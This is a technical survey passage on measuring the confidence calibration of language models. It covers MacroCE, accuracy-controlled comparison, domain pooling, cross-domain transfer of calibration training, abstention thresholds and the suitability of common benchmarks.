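Most benchmarks don't come with known probabilities, so some researchers have tried to remove the influence of accuracy from the score itself. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, proposed the macro-average calibration error, or MacroCE. It averages the distance from the ideal confidence separately for right and wrong answers and gives the two averages equal weight:

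MacroCE = ½ × [mean of (1 − s) over right answers + mean of s over wrong answers],

where s is the confidence. The simpler instance-level calibration error (ICE) is the mean distance over all answers together, so whichever kind of answer is more common dominates it.

Si and colleagues tested a system that finds passages in Wikipedia and extracts answers from them. When they resampled its answers to give accuracies of 10%, 50% and 90%, ECE and ICE changed greatly but MacroCE stayed nearly the same. They also tried temperature scaling, which recalibrates a model by adjusting a single number to make all its probabilities more or less extreme. On the system's usual questions, this lowered ECE from 0.304 to 0.047, but MacroCE only from 0.445 to 0.425. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the average accuracy on earlier questions produced the lowest ECE, 0.020, but a MacroCE of 0.500.

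The formula explains these results. It simplifies to

MacroCE = ½ × [1 − (mean confidence when right − mean confidence when wrong)].

A model that always reports the same confidence gets a MacroCE of exactly 0.5, whatever its accuracy. But MacroCE also leaves out most of calibration. It measures a kind of discrimination, because it depends only on the gap between average confidence on right answers and on wrong ones. A model with 0.95 confidence in its right answers and 0.85 in its wrong ones gets a MacroCE of 0.45, and so does a model with 0.15 in its right answers and 0.05 in its wrong ones.

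It also isn't a proper score. In a large sample, a model minimizes it by stating a confidence of 1 for every answer whose chance of being right is above the model's overall accuracy, and 0 for every other answer.

| Confidences | ECE | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|
| As stated: 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.463 |
| Recalibrated: 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80 | 0 | 0.477 |
| Extreme: 0, 0 and 1 | 0.42 | 0.401 |

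Recalibration makes MacroCE worse. The extreme confidences have the best MacroCE, even though they are 100% for 50 answers, 10 of which are wrong, and 0% for 50 others, 32 of which are right.

Si and colleagues have some evidence that extreme confidence can help users. They asked 20 people, in four groups of five, to judge whether each of 100 answers was correct. The score combined the share of correct answers that people accepted with the share of accepted answers that were correct. People scored 0.46 without confidence information, 0.54 with temperature-scaled confidence, and 0.58 with a method that gave only 0 or 1 as its confidence, depending on whether versions of the model saved during training agreed. That method ranked first by MacroCE and last by ECE. However, the task was a choice between accepting and rejecting, which suits a confidence of 0 or 1. Si and colleagues acknowledge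 that other applications need intermediate values.

### The three comparisons in ACE

Yang and colleagues keep ECE and the Brier score but change which answers they use to compare two models. Their framework, accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE), has three versions.

**Instance-aligned** comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so the two models have the same accuracy on the remaining questions. In the paper's experiments, this kept between 55% and 93% of the questions, with a median of 78%.

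**Distribution-aligned** comparison keeps every answer but changes the weights. If model A has accuracy a_A and model B has a lower accuracy a_B, each of A's answers gets the weight

a_B / a_A if it is right, and (1 − a_B) / (1 − a_A) if it is wrong.

These weights bring A's accuracy down to B's. In the opening example, they are 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71 for right answers and 0.40 / 0.15 = 2.67 for wrong ones. They raise A's ECE from 0.05 to 0.30, equal to B's. The method is meant to produce this tie when both models' stated confidence is always 0.9.

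**Candidate-aligned** comparison pools both models' answers to each question and has each model judge every answer. If e(x) is a model's confidence that candidate answer x is correct, and y(x) is 1 if x is correct and 0 if not, the model's Brier score is the mean of (e(x) − y(x))² over all candidates. This comparison can also reveal whether a model favours its own answers.

The paper applies ACE to eight pairs of models on five datasets of factual and reasoning questions. Three pairs differ in size, and five compare the same model with more and less reasoning. Before any adjustment, the difference in accuracy within a pair correlated at −0.67 with the difference in ECE (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45). We would expect a negative correlation whether higher accuracy mechanically lowers ECE or stronger models really do judge their own answers better.

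ACE changed which model ranked as better calibrated in 265 of 720 comparisons between ordinary and adjusted rankings, or 37%. The comparisons covered three sources of confidence (verbalized confidence, P(True) and answer consistency) and two scores. The rate of reversal ranged from 0% to 53% for pairs of models that differed in size and reached 65% in one setting for pairs that differed in reasoning. Reversals were more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than 10 points.

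Many of these reversals could be due to chance. When the researchers resampled the questions, only 122 of the 265 reversals held in at least 95% of the samples. They also applied a stricter test, which required clear differences in opposite directions before and after adjustment. With ECE, the share of combinations of models, dataset and confidence source that had a reversal in at least one of the three versions fell from 72% to 26% under this test. With the Brier score, it fell from 70% to 38%.

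The three versions can also give conflicting results. The next table compares two sizes of Qwen2.5 on trivia questions, using verbalized confidence. The larger model answered 71.7% of the questions correctly and the smaller one 41.4%.

| Comparison | ECE, 72 billion parameters | ECE, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.206 | 0.328 |
| Instance-aligned | 0.276 | 0.270 |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.400 | 0.328 |
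| Candidate-aligned | 0.186 | 0.284 |

The larger model is clearly better in two rows, clearly worse in one and about equal in the other. Yang and colleagues recommend distribution-aligned comparison as the default, instance-aligned comparison as a check and candidate-aligned comparison as a diagnostic.

### Two calibrated models

A hypothetical case, which the paper does not discuss, casts doubt on this recommendation. Suppose one model always gives a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, while another always gives 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so they should tie in a fair comparison of calibration.

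To lower the stronger model's accuracy to 0.6, ACE weights the model's right answers by 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 and its wrong answers by 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. The model's confidence is still 0.9, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.3. The table shows the results of other adjustments. The last row assumes that the stronger model solves every question the weaker one solves.

| Comparison | ECE, model at 0.9 | ECE, model at 0.6 |
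|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0 | 0 |
| Stronger model reweighted to 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Weaker model reweighted to 0.9 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Both reweighted to 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Instance-aligned | 0.04 | 0.26 |

The choice of target accuracy determines which model looks miscalibrated. ACE always adjusts the more accurate model down to the accuracy of the less accurate one. Here that makes the stronger model look miscalibrated, while the instance-aligned comparison does the same to the weaker model.

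The paper comes closest to answering this in its appendix, where it states that reweighting is valid on the assumption that the confidence a model gives to right answers, and the confidence it gives to wrong ones, would stay the same if accuracy changed. That holds for a model that always states 0.9, but not for one whose confidence falls on harder questions. If harder questions lowered the stronger model's accuracy to 0.6, its confidence would also have to fall to 0.6 for it to stay calibrated. Reweighting raises the share of wrong answers but keeps the confidence given to right and wrong answers fixed, so it leaves out the ability to adjust confidence to difficulty, which a calibration test is supposed to measure.

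The problem also affects models whose confidence varies. Reweighting multiplies the odds of being right by the same factor at every level of confidence. Here the factor is 1/6, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into 1.5 to 1. Any calibrated model that is ever unsure will therefore look miscalibrated after reweighting. A perfectly calibrated model that stated 0.717 for every trivia answer would have an ECE of 0.30 after the same reweighting, so the larger Qwen model's adjusted ECE of 0.40 is much weaker evidence of poor calibration than it looks.

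### The objection to grouping answers by outcome

Statisticians have a general objection to this kind of adjustment. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, start from the two ways of splitting up the joint distribution of forecasts F and outcomes Y:

P(F, Y) = P(F) × P(Y | F) = P(Y) × P(F | Y).

Calibration concerns P(Y | F), the distribution of outcomes given a forecast. Grouping answers by whether they were right gives P(F | Y), the distribution of forecasts given an outcome, which describes discrimination. Lerch and colleagues advise against grouping forecasts by outcome to judge them, because this can make an ideal forecast look worse than a deliberately bad one.

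A simulation of 10,000 numerical outcomes demonstrates this. One forecaster makes the best possible prediction each time, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to that prediction. Over all the outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist has the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. Judging forecasts only after extreme events, such as disasters, can therefore favor a forecaster who always predicts them.

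Weighting by outcome causes the same trouble as selecting by outcome. Lerch and colleagues explain that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. For a right-or-wrong answer with a true chance q of being right, and weights w₁ for right answers and w₀ for wrong ones, the best confidence to state is no longer q but

w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

ACE weights correct answers by 0.67 and wrong answers by 4. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.9 gives an expected weighted Brier score of 0.33, where lower is better. Stating 0.6 gives 0.24, the lowest expected score for such an answer. The stronger model can therefore improve its adjusted score by understating its confidence.

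The same objection applies to MacroCE and the instance-aligned comparison. In ACE's experiments, the instance-aligned and distribution-aligned versions agreed in 79% of cases on whether the ECE ranking reversed. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both versions select or weight answers by whether they were correct.

These measures are still useful, but they do not measure calibration. AUROC also compares right answers with wrong ones, and it is a sound measure of discrimination. A model's confidence on questions that both models got wrong is worth knowing, particularly for someone worried about confident errors.

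Candidate-aligned comparison largely avoids the objection because it weights every candidate answer equally. Two models that were calibrated on the shared pool would both have an ECE of 0. The method's drawback is that judging a list of answers differs from stating confidence in one's own, and a model may do only one of them well.

An evaluator can group a model's own answers by stated confidence instead of by outcome. Among answers given with 0.9 confidence, the two models in the opening example are right 85% and 60% of the time, so a user can trust that number more from the first model. The two calibrated models both lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals stated confidence, so neither looks worse.

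This comparison doesn't show whether a model's confidence changes with difficulty or just happens to match its accuracy on that test. To tell these apart, the evaluator has to vary the difficulty, as LifeEval does, or match questions by how hard they are for each model. A model that always states a confidence of 0.9 may look well calibrated at one level of difficulty, but its confidence won't fall when the questions get harder.

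## Comparing and combining scores from different domains

A model can look perfectly calibrated on a mixed test even though it is miscalibrated in every domain. Suppose it states a confidence of 0.8 on each of 1,000 questions, half of them mathematical and half factual. It gets 450 of the mathematics questions right and 350 of the factual ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.8, the same as its confidence, so its ECE is 0. But it is underconfident by 0.10 in mathematics and overconfident by 0.10 on facts, so each domain has an ECE of 0.10. Someone who asks it only factual questions will get 30 wrong answers per 100 instead of the 20 they would expect from its stated confidence.

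### Why pooling hides errors

Let G_db be the sum of confidence minus outcome (1 or 0) over the answers from domain d in bin b. If domain d has n_d of the n answers, then

ECE of domain d = (1/n_d) Σ_b |G_db|

pooled ECE = (1/n) Σ_b |Σ_d G_db|.

Weighting each domain's ECE by its share of the answers, n_d/n, gives

size-weighted average = (1/n) Σ_b Σ_d |G_db|.

The pooled ECE never exceeds the size-weighted average of the domains' ECEs because, in each bin, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values (the triangle inequality). The two are equal only if no bin contains domains with errors in opposite directions. In the example, the single bin has G = −50 for mathematics and +50 for facts, so the pooled ECE is 0 / 1,000 = 0 and the average is 100 / 1,000 = 0.1.

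The proof requires the same bins for every domain and for the pooled data. Equal-mass bins usually don't meet this condition, because their boundaries depend on which answers the evaluator includes. When the bins differ, the pooled ECE can be higher than the average of the domains' ECEs.

Chance alone can make the average domain ECE higher than the pooled ECE, so a gap between them isn't proof that errors in different domains cancel when pooled. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at about 0.8 confidence, spread evenly over ten bins. Its pooled ECE would be about 0.03 by chance. If the answers are split into four equal domains, each bin holds 25 answers instead of 100, and the average domain ECE is about 0.06.

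Brier scores combine more simply, since the pooled score is exactly the size-weighted average of the domain scores. In the opening example, the domains score 0.10 and 0.22, and the pooled score is 0.16. Pooling does change the components of the score, however. Each domain has a reliability term of 0.01, but the pooled reliability term is 0, and the pooled uncertainty term is 0.01 higher than the average of the domains' uncertainty terms.

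Pooling domains can raise or lower AUROC. If the model stated 0.9 for every mathematics answer and 0.7 for every factual one, its AUROC would be 0.5 within each domain and 0.66 on the pooled answers. The increase would come entirely from differences between the domains. If the model instead stated 0.6 when right and 0.5 when wrong in mathematics, and 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong on facts, its AUROC would be 1 within each domain but only 0.58 on the pooled answers, because wrong factual answers would rank above right mathematical ones.

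### Choosing a summary

The choice of summary matters even more when domains differ in size, as they do in most benchmarks. Suppose a test has 900 mathematics questions and 100 factual ones. The model again states 0.8 confidence in every answer, but it gets 85% of the mathematics questions and 50% of the factual ones right.

| Summary | ECE |
|---|---|
| All answers pooled | 0.015 |
| Average weighted by size | 0.075 |
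| Average with equal weights | 0.175 |
| Worst domain | 0.30 |

Pooling suits a user whose questions come in the same 9-to-1 mix and who cares only about the overall match between confidence and accuracy. The size-weighted average keeps the mix but doesn't let errors in different domains cancel out. Equal weights stop the largest domain from dominating, but the result then depends on how the evaluator divides the questions into domains. For example, splitting mathematics into algebra and geometry would make it count as two domains instead of one.

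The worst-domain figure suits a developer who wants a minimum standard in every domain, but it is also the noisiest. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 100 answers at 0.8 confidence in each of four domains, the ECE of a single domain would average 0.03, while the highest of the four would average 0.06. Small domains are the most likely to come out worst by chance.

A stricter option is to require calibration within every group. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) argues that ordinary calibration is too weak a promise for language models, because their accuracy varies so much between tasks. Its example is a model that is underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about citations for theorems in functional analysis. Multicalibration asks instead that

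P(correct | confidence = p, question in group g) = p

for every confidence p and every group g in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so a physics question can count towards science, towards multiple choice and towards long questions. In the opening example, the model would satisfy the condition for its two domains by stating 0.9 in mathematics and 0.7 on facts.

Like ordinary calibration, the condition doesn't require any discrimination within a domain. It also covers only the listed groups, so a model can be calibrated on facts as a whole but overconfident about recent events. Adding groups leaves fewer answers for estimating accuracy in each one. If 1,000 questions are split evenly across four domains and ten confidence levels, each combination has only 25 answers.

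### Chance levels

Domains often differ in format as well as subject, and a lucky guess is much more likely with some formats than with others. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of questions, guesses at random on the rest and always states a confidence of 0.8. With k options, its accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4/k. If it always knew when it was guessing and stated a lower confidence on those questions, its AUROC would be (0.6 + 0.2/k)/(0.6 + 0.4/k).

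| Format | Accuracy | Overconfidence at 0.8 | AUROC if it knew when it was guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Ten options | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| Four options | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Two options | 0.80 | 0 | 0.88 |

The model has the same amount of knowledge and expresses confidence in the same way in every row, but its overconfidence ranges from 0.20 to 0. Its best possible AUROC falls because some correct answers are lucky guesses, and no signal of knowledge can distinguish those from unlucky guesses.

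A common correction rescales accuracy so that chance becomes 0, using (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where a is accuracy and k is the number of options. Applying it to confidence as well multiplies the gap between confidence and accuracy by k/(k − 1). The gap of 0.10 for four options becomes 0.13 and the gap of 0 for two options stays at 0, so the correction doesn't recover the open-ended result. Comparing domains in the same format, or reporting each format separately, is safer.

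Accuracy on an individual question can also fall below chance. A model that reliably picks the same wrong option has an accuracy near 0 on that question, compared with the 25% it would get by guessing among four options.

### Matching by accuracy or by difficulty

Even when the format is the same, a difference in scores between two sets of questions may reflect their difficulty rather than the quality of the model's confidence. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) studies this problem with languages instead of domains. Its main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-option exam questions, professionally translated from English into 16 African languages. Seven models answered each question four times, with the options reordered each time, and their confidence was the token probability of the letter they chose.

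The AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where accuracy was about half as high. Grimbly then changed which English answers the comparison used.

| English answers used | African minus English AUROC |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.22 |
| Correct answers discarded at random until accuracy matches | −0.22 |
| Harder questions given more weight until accuracy matches | 0.00 |
| Same English difficulty in both languages | −0.12 to −0.20 |

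Discarding right answers at random has no effect because the remaining ones have the same spread of confidence. Giving more weight to hard questions closes the gap because the models' confidence poorly separates right from wrong answers on hard English questions too. On the hardest tenth, the English AUROC was only 0.54.

For the last row, Grimbly sorted the questions into ten groups by how often other models got the English version wrong, and compared the languages within each group. Between 54% and 91% of the original gap remained, depending on the difficulty score and the weighting. This test can't separate weaker confidence in the African languages from questions that are harder for the model in those languages. The models still answered the African versions less accurately in almost every group, and the AUROC gap was close to zero where the accuracies were equal.

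The ECE gap even reversed, with the African languages 0.19 higher than English on all questions but 0.09 lower than English on the hardest English questions alone. Grimbly recommends publishing the raw gap alongside a difficulty-adjusted one, and naming the questions and difficulty score used for the adjustment.

### Mathematics against facts

Comparing mathematics with facts is even harder than comparing translations, because no factual question is the counterpart of a given algebra problem. An evaluator could use other models' error rates as a common scale, but two questions that 40% of those models miss are equally hard only for that group of models. If many of them had extra training in mathematics, the scale would understate how hard mathematics is for a general model. Grimbly's scale was weak even for translations of the same questions, with a correlation of only 0.35 between accuracy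 on a question in English and in African languages.

This limits claims such as "the model knows its limits in mathematics but not on facts". The raw scores can show that the model's confidence is less reliable on one set of questions, but not that the subject is the reason. Matching accuracy, as accuracy-controlled evaluation does for pairs of models, adds the distortions described in the last section.

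One useful comparison, which doesn't require shared questions, holds the error rate fixed. Grimbly used each model's error rate in English as a limit and measured the share of African-language questions it could answer, most confident first, without exceeding that limit. The share was 7.6%. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 50.8%, so low accuracy accounts for about half of the shortfall from 100% and poor ranking for the rest. Recalibrating each language separately cut the African-language ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left the share at 7.5%, since it didn't change the order of the answers.

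The same calculation works for domains. The model in the opening example has a 10% error rate in mathematics. It gives every factual answer the same confidence, so it can't use confidence to select a subset with an error rate that low, and its factual coverage at that rate is 0. If it ranked its factual answers perfectly, it could answer 388 of the 500, or 78%, without exceeding that rate.

### What studies find by domain

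Another way to avoid the problem is to compare two models within each domain and check whether the same one scores better every time. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) does this for six reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts, all with about 32 billion parameters. It uses two sets of factual questions, and mathematical and non-mathematical subsets of two multiple-choice exams, with 1,000 questions from each. The models chose one of ten phrases to express their confidence, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

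Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did better on all three measures (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. Their full results contain a fourth exception, on exam mathematics, where the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen had a higher ECE (0.105) than its counterpart (0.094). They also list identical figures, to three decimals, for two reasoning models on all six sets. This is probably a copying error, in which case the evidence covers five models.

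The GLM-4 family shows how the results vary by domain.

| Questions | Accuracy, non-reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | ECE, non-reasoning | ECE, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.084 | 0.029 |
| NonambigQA (facts) | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.246 | 0.209 |
| SuperGPQA, mathematics | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.208 | 0.112 |
| SuperGPQA, other subjects | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.460 | 0.327 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.067 | 0.072 |
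| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.250 | 0.124 |

On each exam, both models have a lower ECE in mathematics than in other subjects, but they are also more accurate there. Where accuracy is similar, ECE differs much less between domains. The non-reasoning model is 61% to 64% accurate on three question sets, one each from mathematics, facts and other exam subjects, and its ECE is between 0.21 and 0.25 on all three. The reasoning model is equally accurate on SuperGPQA mathematics and the non-mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, with ECEs of 0.112 and 0.124.

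The benefit of reasoning, on the other hand, can't come only from higher accuracy. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, the two models were equally accurate, but the reasoning model's ECE was 0.13 lower. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model was less accurate but still had the lower ECE.

All three exceptions that Yoon and colleagues acknowledge concern AUROC on multiple-choice questions, two of them in mathematics. They attribute these to the answer options, which give the model a hint that open-ended questions don't. A non-reasoning model tends to state 95% confidence when the answer it worked out is among the options, and to pick the nearest option and state 85% when it isn't. This separates right answers from wrong ones quite well, even though both numbers may be far too high.

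The calibration advantage of reasoning models on hard factual questions seems to depend on how the prompt asks for confidence. Yoon and colleagues repeated the factual tests with one reasoning model from each of four families, asking for a plain number instead of a phrase. All four still had a lower ECE than their non-reasoning counterparts on TriviaQA, but only one did on the harder NonambigQA. Two others had an ECE higher by less than 0.01, and the GLM-4 reasoning model had an ECE of 0.306, compared with 0.217 for the non-reasoning one.

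The same study offers some evidence of why reasoning helps calibration. When the researchers removed backtracking and alternative ideas from R1-Distill-Qwen's traces, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning. They ran this test only on the factual sets, where cutting the reasoning short has little effect on accuracy, so the result is weaker evidence about mathematics.

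Wu and colleagues found near-zero ECE for frontier models on MedQA but severe overconfidence on the factual questions in SimpleQA. They conclude that models struggle to express uncertainty when they lack a specific piece of knowledge. That may be right, but SimpleQA also covers different subjects, is much harder, and is open-ended where MedQA is multiple choice, so this comparison alone can't isolate the cause.

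### Does trained calibration carry over?

Developers can train a model to state better-calibrated confidence, usually on questions from one domain. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained models on mathematics and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks, three complex reasoning benchmarks and three factual ones. Its method starts from the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which is correctness minus the Brier penalty. The model also states its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the model loses reward for any gap between its confidence in the reasoning and its confidence in the answer. If the answer is wrong, it loses reward for stating confidence in the reasoning. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B.

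| Source of confidence | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other domains | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Training for correctness only | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate confidence estimator | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| RL-ARC | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

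Judging by ECE, calibration carried over very well, but the AUROC results were less encouraging. The AUROC of the separate estimator, which Lee and Lee trained on mathematics, fell from 0.72 to 0.51, barely better than random. RL-ARC reached only 0.54 outside mathematics.

The Brier score supports the less encouraging view that the RL-ARC model mostly carried a lower general level of confidence from mathematics to other domains. Averaged over the six benchmarks outside mathematics, its accuracy was 47% and its Brier score was 0.26. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy on that benchmark would have produced a Brier score of at most 0.47 × 0.53 = 0.25. The newer Qwen3-8B did better outside mathematics, with an ECE of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.69, although its AUROC in mathematics was higher, at 0.83.

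The average also hides a difference between domains. For Qwen2.5-7B trained with RL-ARC, the ECE was 0.14 on complex reasoning and 0.19 on facts.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, found a much larger failure. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The trained model's accuracy fell from 81% on AMC, a set of competition problems, to 13% on the factual questions of NQ, and its ECE rose from 0.080 to 0.730. These figures imply a mean confidence between 0.73 and 0.89 on AMC, and of about 0.86 on NQ if the model was overconfident throughout that benchmark. The model apparently stated about the same confidence on both benchmarks despite being far less accurate on NQ, which is an extreme case of the hard-easy effect.

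Surprisingly, the same reward gave an average ECE of about 0.2 outside mathematics in one paper and 0.6 to 0.8 on facts in the other. The reported accuracies also differ greatly. After this training, Lee and Lee's Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40% on the three factual benchmarks, while the larger and newer model in the other study scored between 3% and 26% on its five. Different questions, prompts or graders could explain much of the disagreement, and a strict grader would make the transfer look worse than it was.

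Training on facts seems to improve calibration on mathematics, although Zhang and colleagues say that transfer in this direction is also poor. They trained the smaller Qwen3-4B once on each domain. Its ECE on AMC was 0.383 before any training, 0.131 after training on mathematics and 0.103 after training on facts. The version trained on facts had lower ECE than the version trained on mathematics on four of the five mathematics benchmarks, but lower accuracy and AUROC on all five. Its ECE may be lower because a small model gets most factual questions wrong, so training on them teaches it to state low confidence, which also lowers its ECE on hard mathematics.

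Their remedy is to retrain the model on the new domain without an answer key. The model answers each question 32 times. The most common answer is treated as correct, and the target confidence for each answer is the share of responses that agree with it. To keep training from simply increasing the model's agreement with itself, the targets come from a slowly updated record of earlier responses. On NQ this cut the ECE of the mathematics-trained model from 0.730 to 0.290 and raised its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.86. The remaining error is large, and the method cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives almost every time.

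### Tracking accuracy or tracking consistency

What a model learns from such training may depend on how close the new questions are to the old ones. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the correct option. The researchers compared its predictions with that accuracy and with the consistency of its answers, defined as

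consistency = 1 − H / ln k,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities over the k options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option gets all the probability.

A model that is confident in a wrong answer has high consistency but low accuracy. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.90 and the others 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, its consistency is 0.69 whichever option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.90 if the most probable option is correct and at most 0.05 if it isn't.

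Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on held-out topics was 0.73. But Qwen3.5-9B's predictions followed consistency (0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81) on medical questions, and accuracy (0.99) more closely than consistency (0.84) on arithmetic.

The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas the medical test covered new specialties. Yax and colleagues therefore tested every model on every dataset. Models trained on arithmetic made predictions that tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. When models were trained on science or medicine, their predictions tracked consistency on all the datasets. Across individual questions, too, predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more the further a question was from the training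 data.

A model seems to learn both a general way to check how settled its answer is and a domain-specific memory of which kinds of question it gets right. Only the first carries over to new domains, so a model calibrated in one domain will probably miss its most confident mistakes in another. For example, the predictions never fell below 25% on the four-option medical questions, even though accuracy was near 0 on many of them because the model consistently chose the same wrong option. The carry-over of the general check fits Müller and colleagues' finding that answer consistency was informative across datasets.

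The results for whole datasets are correlations, which don't show whether the predictions were accurate. The comparison across individual questions uses the size of the errors, but only to show whether a prediction was closer to accuracy or to consistency. The models answered without reasoning first, so the pattern may differ for models that reason before answering.

### Moving a threshold to new questions

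Many applications use confidence only to decide whether to answer. For them, it matters whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on another. A threshold chosen on part of a dataset usually works on the rest of it. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) chose thresholds on a random half of a test set to produce a target abstention rate. On the other half, the actual rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

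In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) moved thresholds for answering between two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (school problems) and MATH (competition problems). Their system generates 16 responses to each question, weights them by quality and answers only if the winning answer's share of the vote exceeds a threshold. They used 200 labelled questions to set the threshold so that the system would answer at most 10% of all questions wrongly, not counting abstentions as errors. This limit is guaranteed on average if the new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones.

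| Model | Threshold from → used on | Wrong, old threshold | Answered, old threshold | Wrong, after 25 new labels | Answered, after 25 new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | GSM8K → MATH | 40.9% | 99% | 6.1% | 19% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | MATH → GSM8K | 0.1% | 9% | 6.4% | 91% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K → MATH | 26.1% | 86% | 8.4% | 41% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K → MATH | 7.3% | 70% | 5.4% | 62% |
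| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH → GSM8K | 14.0% | 82% | 8.5% | 68% |

Gemma's threshold failed badly when moved between easy and hard problems. With a threshold set on easy problems, the system answered nearly all the hard ones and was wrong four times as often as intended. With a threshold set on hard problems, it refused 91% of the easy ones, even though it could solve most of them. Qwen3-1.7B, which is about equally accurate on both datasets, stayed much closer to the target.

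Gu and colleagues split the change in the error rate into two factors: how much more often the vote is wrong on the new dataset, and how much more often a wrong vote gets past the threshold. For Gemma's move to MATH at the 10% target, the first factor was 4.58 and the second was 1.06, so almost all of the failure came from harder questions. For other moves the second factor mattered more, so an evaluator can't assume that correcting for accuracy is enough.

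Both datasets are mathematical, so a threshold can fail without a change of domain. When the domain changes, the causes of failure are even harder to separate. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) also moves a threshold between two datasets, and notes that its datasets differ in topic, difficulty and popularity at once.

Setting a new threshold with just 25 labelled questions from the target dataset brought every error rate in the table to under 10%. With so few labels, the rule is cautious, because it allows at most one wrong answer among the 25. The effect is clearest for Gemma on MATH, where the system then answered only 19% of the questions. It answered 6.1% of all the questions wrongly, so about a third of the answers it gave were wrong. A new threshold doesn't change how the answers are ranked, and Gemma's most confident answers on these problems included many mistakes.

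## What the main benchmarks can show about calibration

Most calibration studies use benchmarks designed to measure accuracy. These benchmarks are informative about calibration only if they have enough questions, a reliable answer key, and a difficulty level at which the model gets many questions right and many wrong. Few of the questions should have leaked into the model's training data. The answer format also has to suit the source of confidence. Token probabilities are easiest to interpret when the answer is a single letter, while measuring answer consistency requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers and names.

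Asking each question many times doesn't make up for a shortage of questions, because a model tends to succeed or fail on the same ones each time. If responses to the same question have a correlation of ρ, then k responses to each of n questions carry about as much information about overall accuracy as

nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent answers. The AIME competition has 30 questions a year. With a correlation of 0.7, 64 responses to each would give 1,920 answers but only as much information as about 43 independent ones.

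Sampling repeated responses to each problem helps measure how much of a model's error comes from random variation in its responses. The capability calibration results of Yang and colleagues on MATH-500 imply that even if a model stated its exact chance of solving each problem, its Brier score on single responses would still be about 0.035 for Olmo 3 7B and 0.024 for gpt-oss-20b. Small differences between scores on this benchmark may therefore come from which responses the evaluator happened to sample.

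### Size, format and saturation

The table lists the main benchmarks in the order mathematics, facts, science and reasoning. "Misses" is the number of questions that a model with the listed high score doesn't get right. A benchmark counts as saturated if its high score is at least 95%, and as nearly saturated if it is at least 90% but below 95%.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer format | Chance level | High score | Misses | Saturated? |
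|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Number | About 0 | 97% (2024) | 40 | Yes |
| MATH-500 | 500 | Number or expression | About 0 | 97% (2025) | 14 | Yes |
| AIME | 30 a year | Whole number, 0–999 | 0.1% | 99.5% (2025) | 0 or 1 | Yes |
| FrontierMath | About 350 | Exact answer | About 0 | 94% (September 2026) | 21 | Nearly |
| TriviaQA | About 11,300 | Short text | About 0 | 82% (2025) | 2,000 | Unclear |
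| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | Short text | About 0 | 72% (November 2025) | 280 | No |
| AA-Omniscience | 6,000 | Short text | About 0 | 39% (2025) | 3,700 | No |
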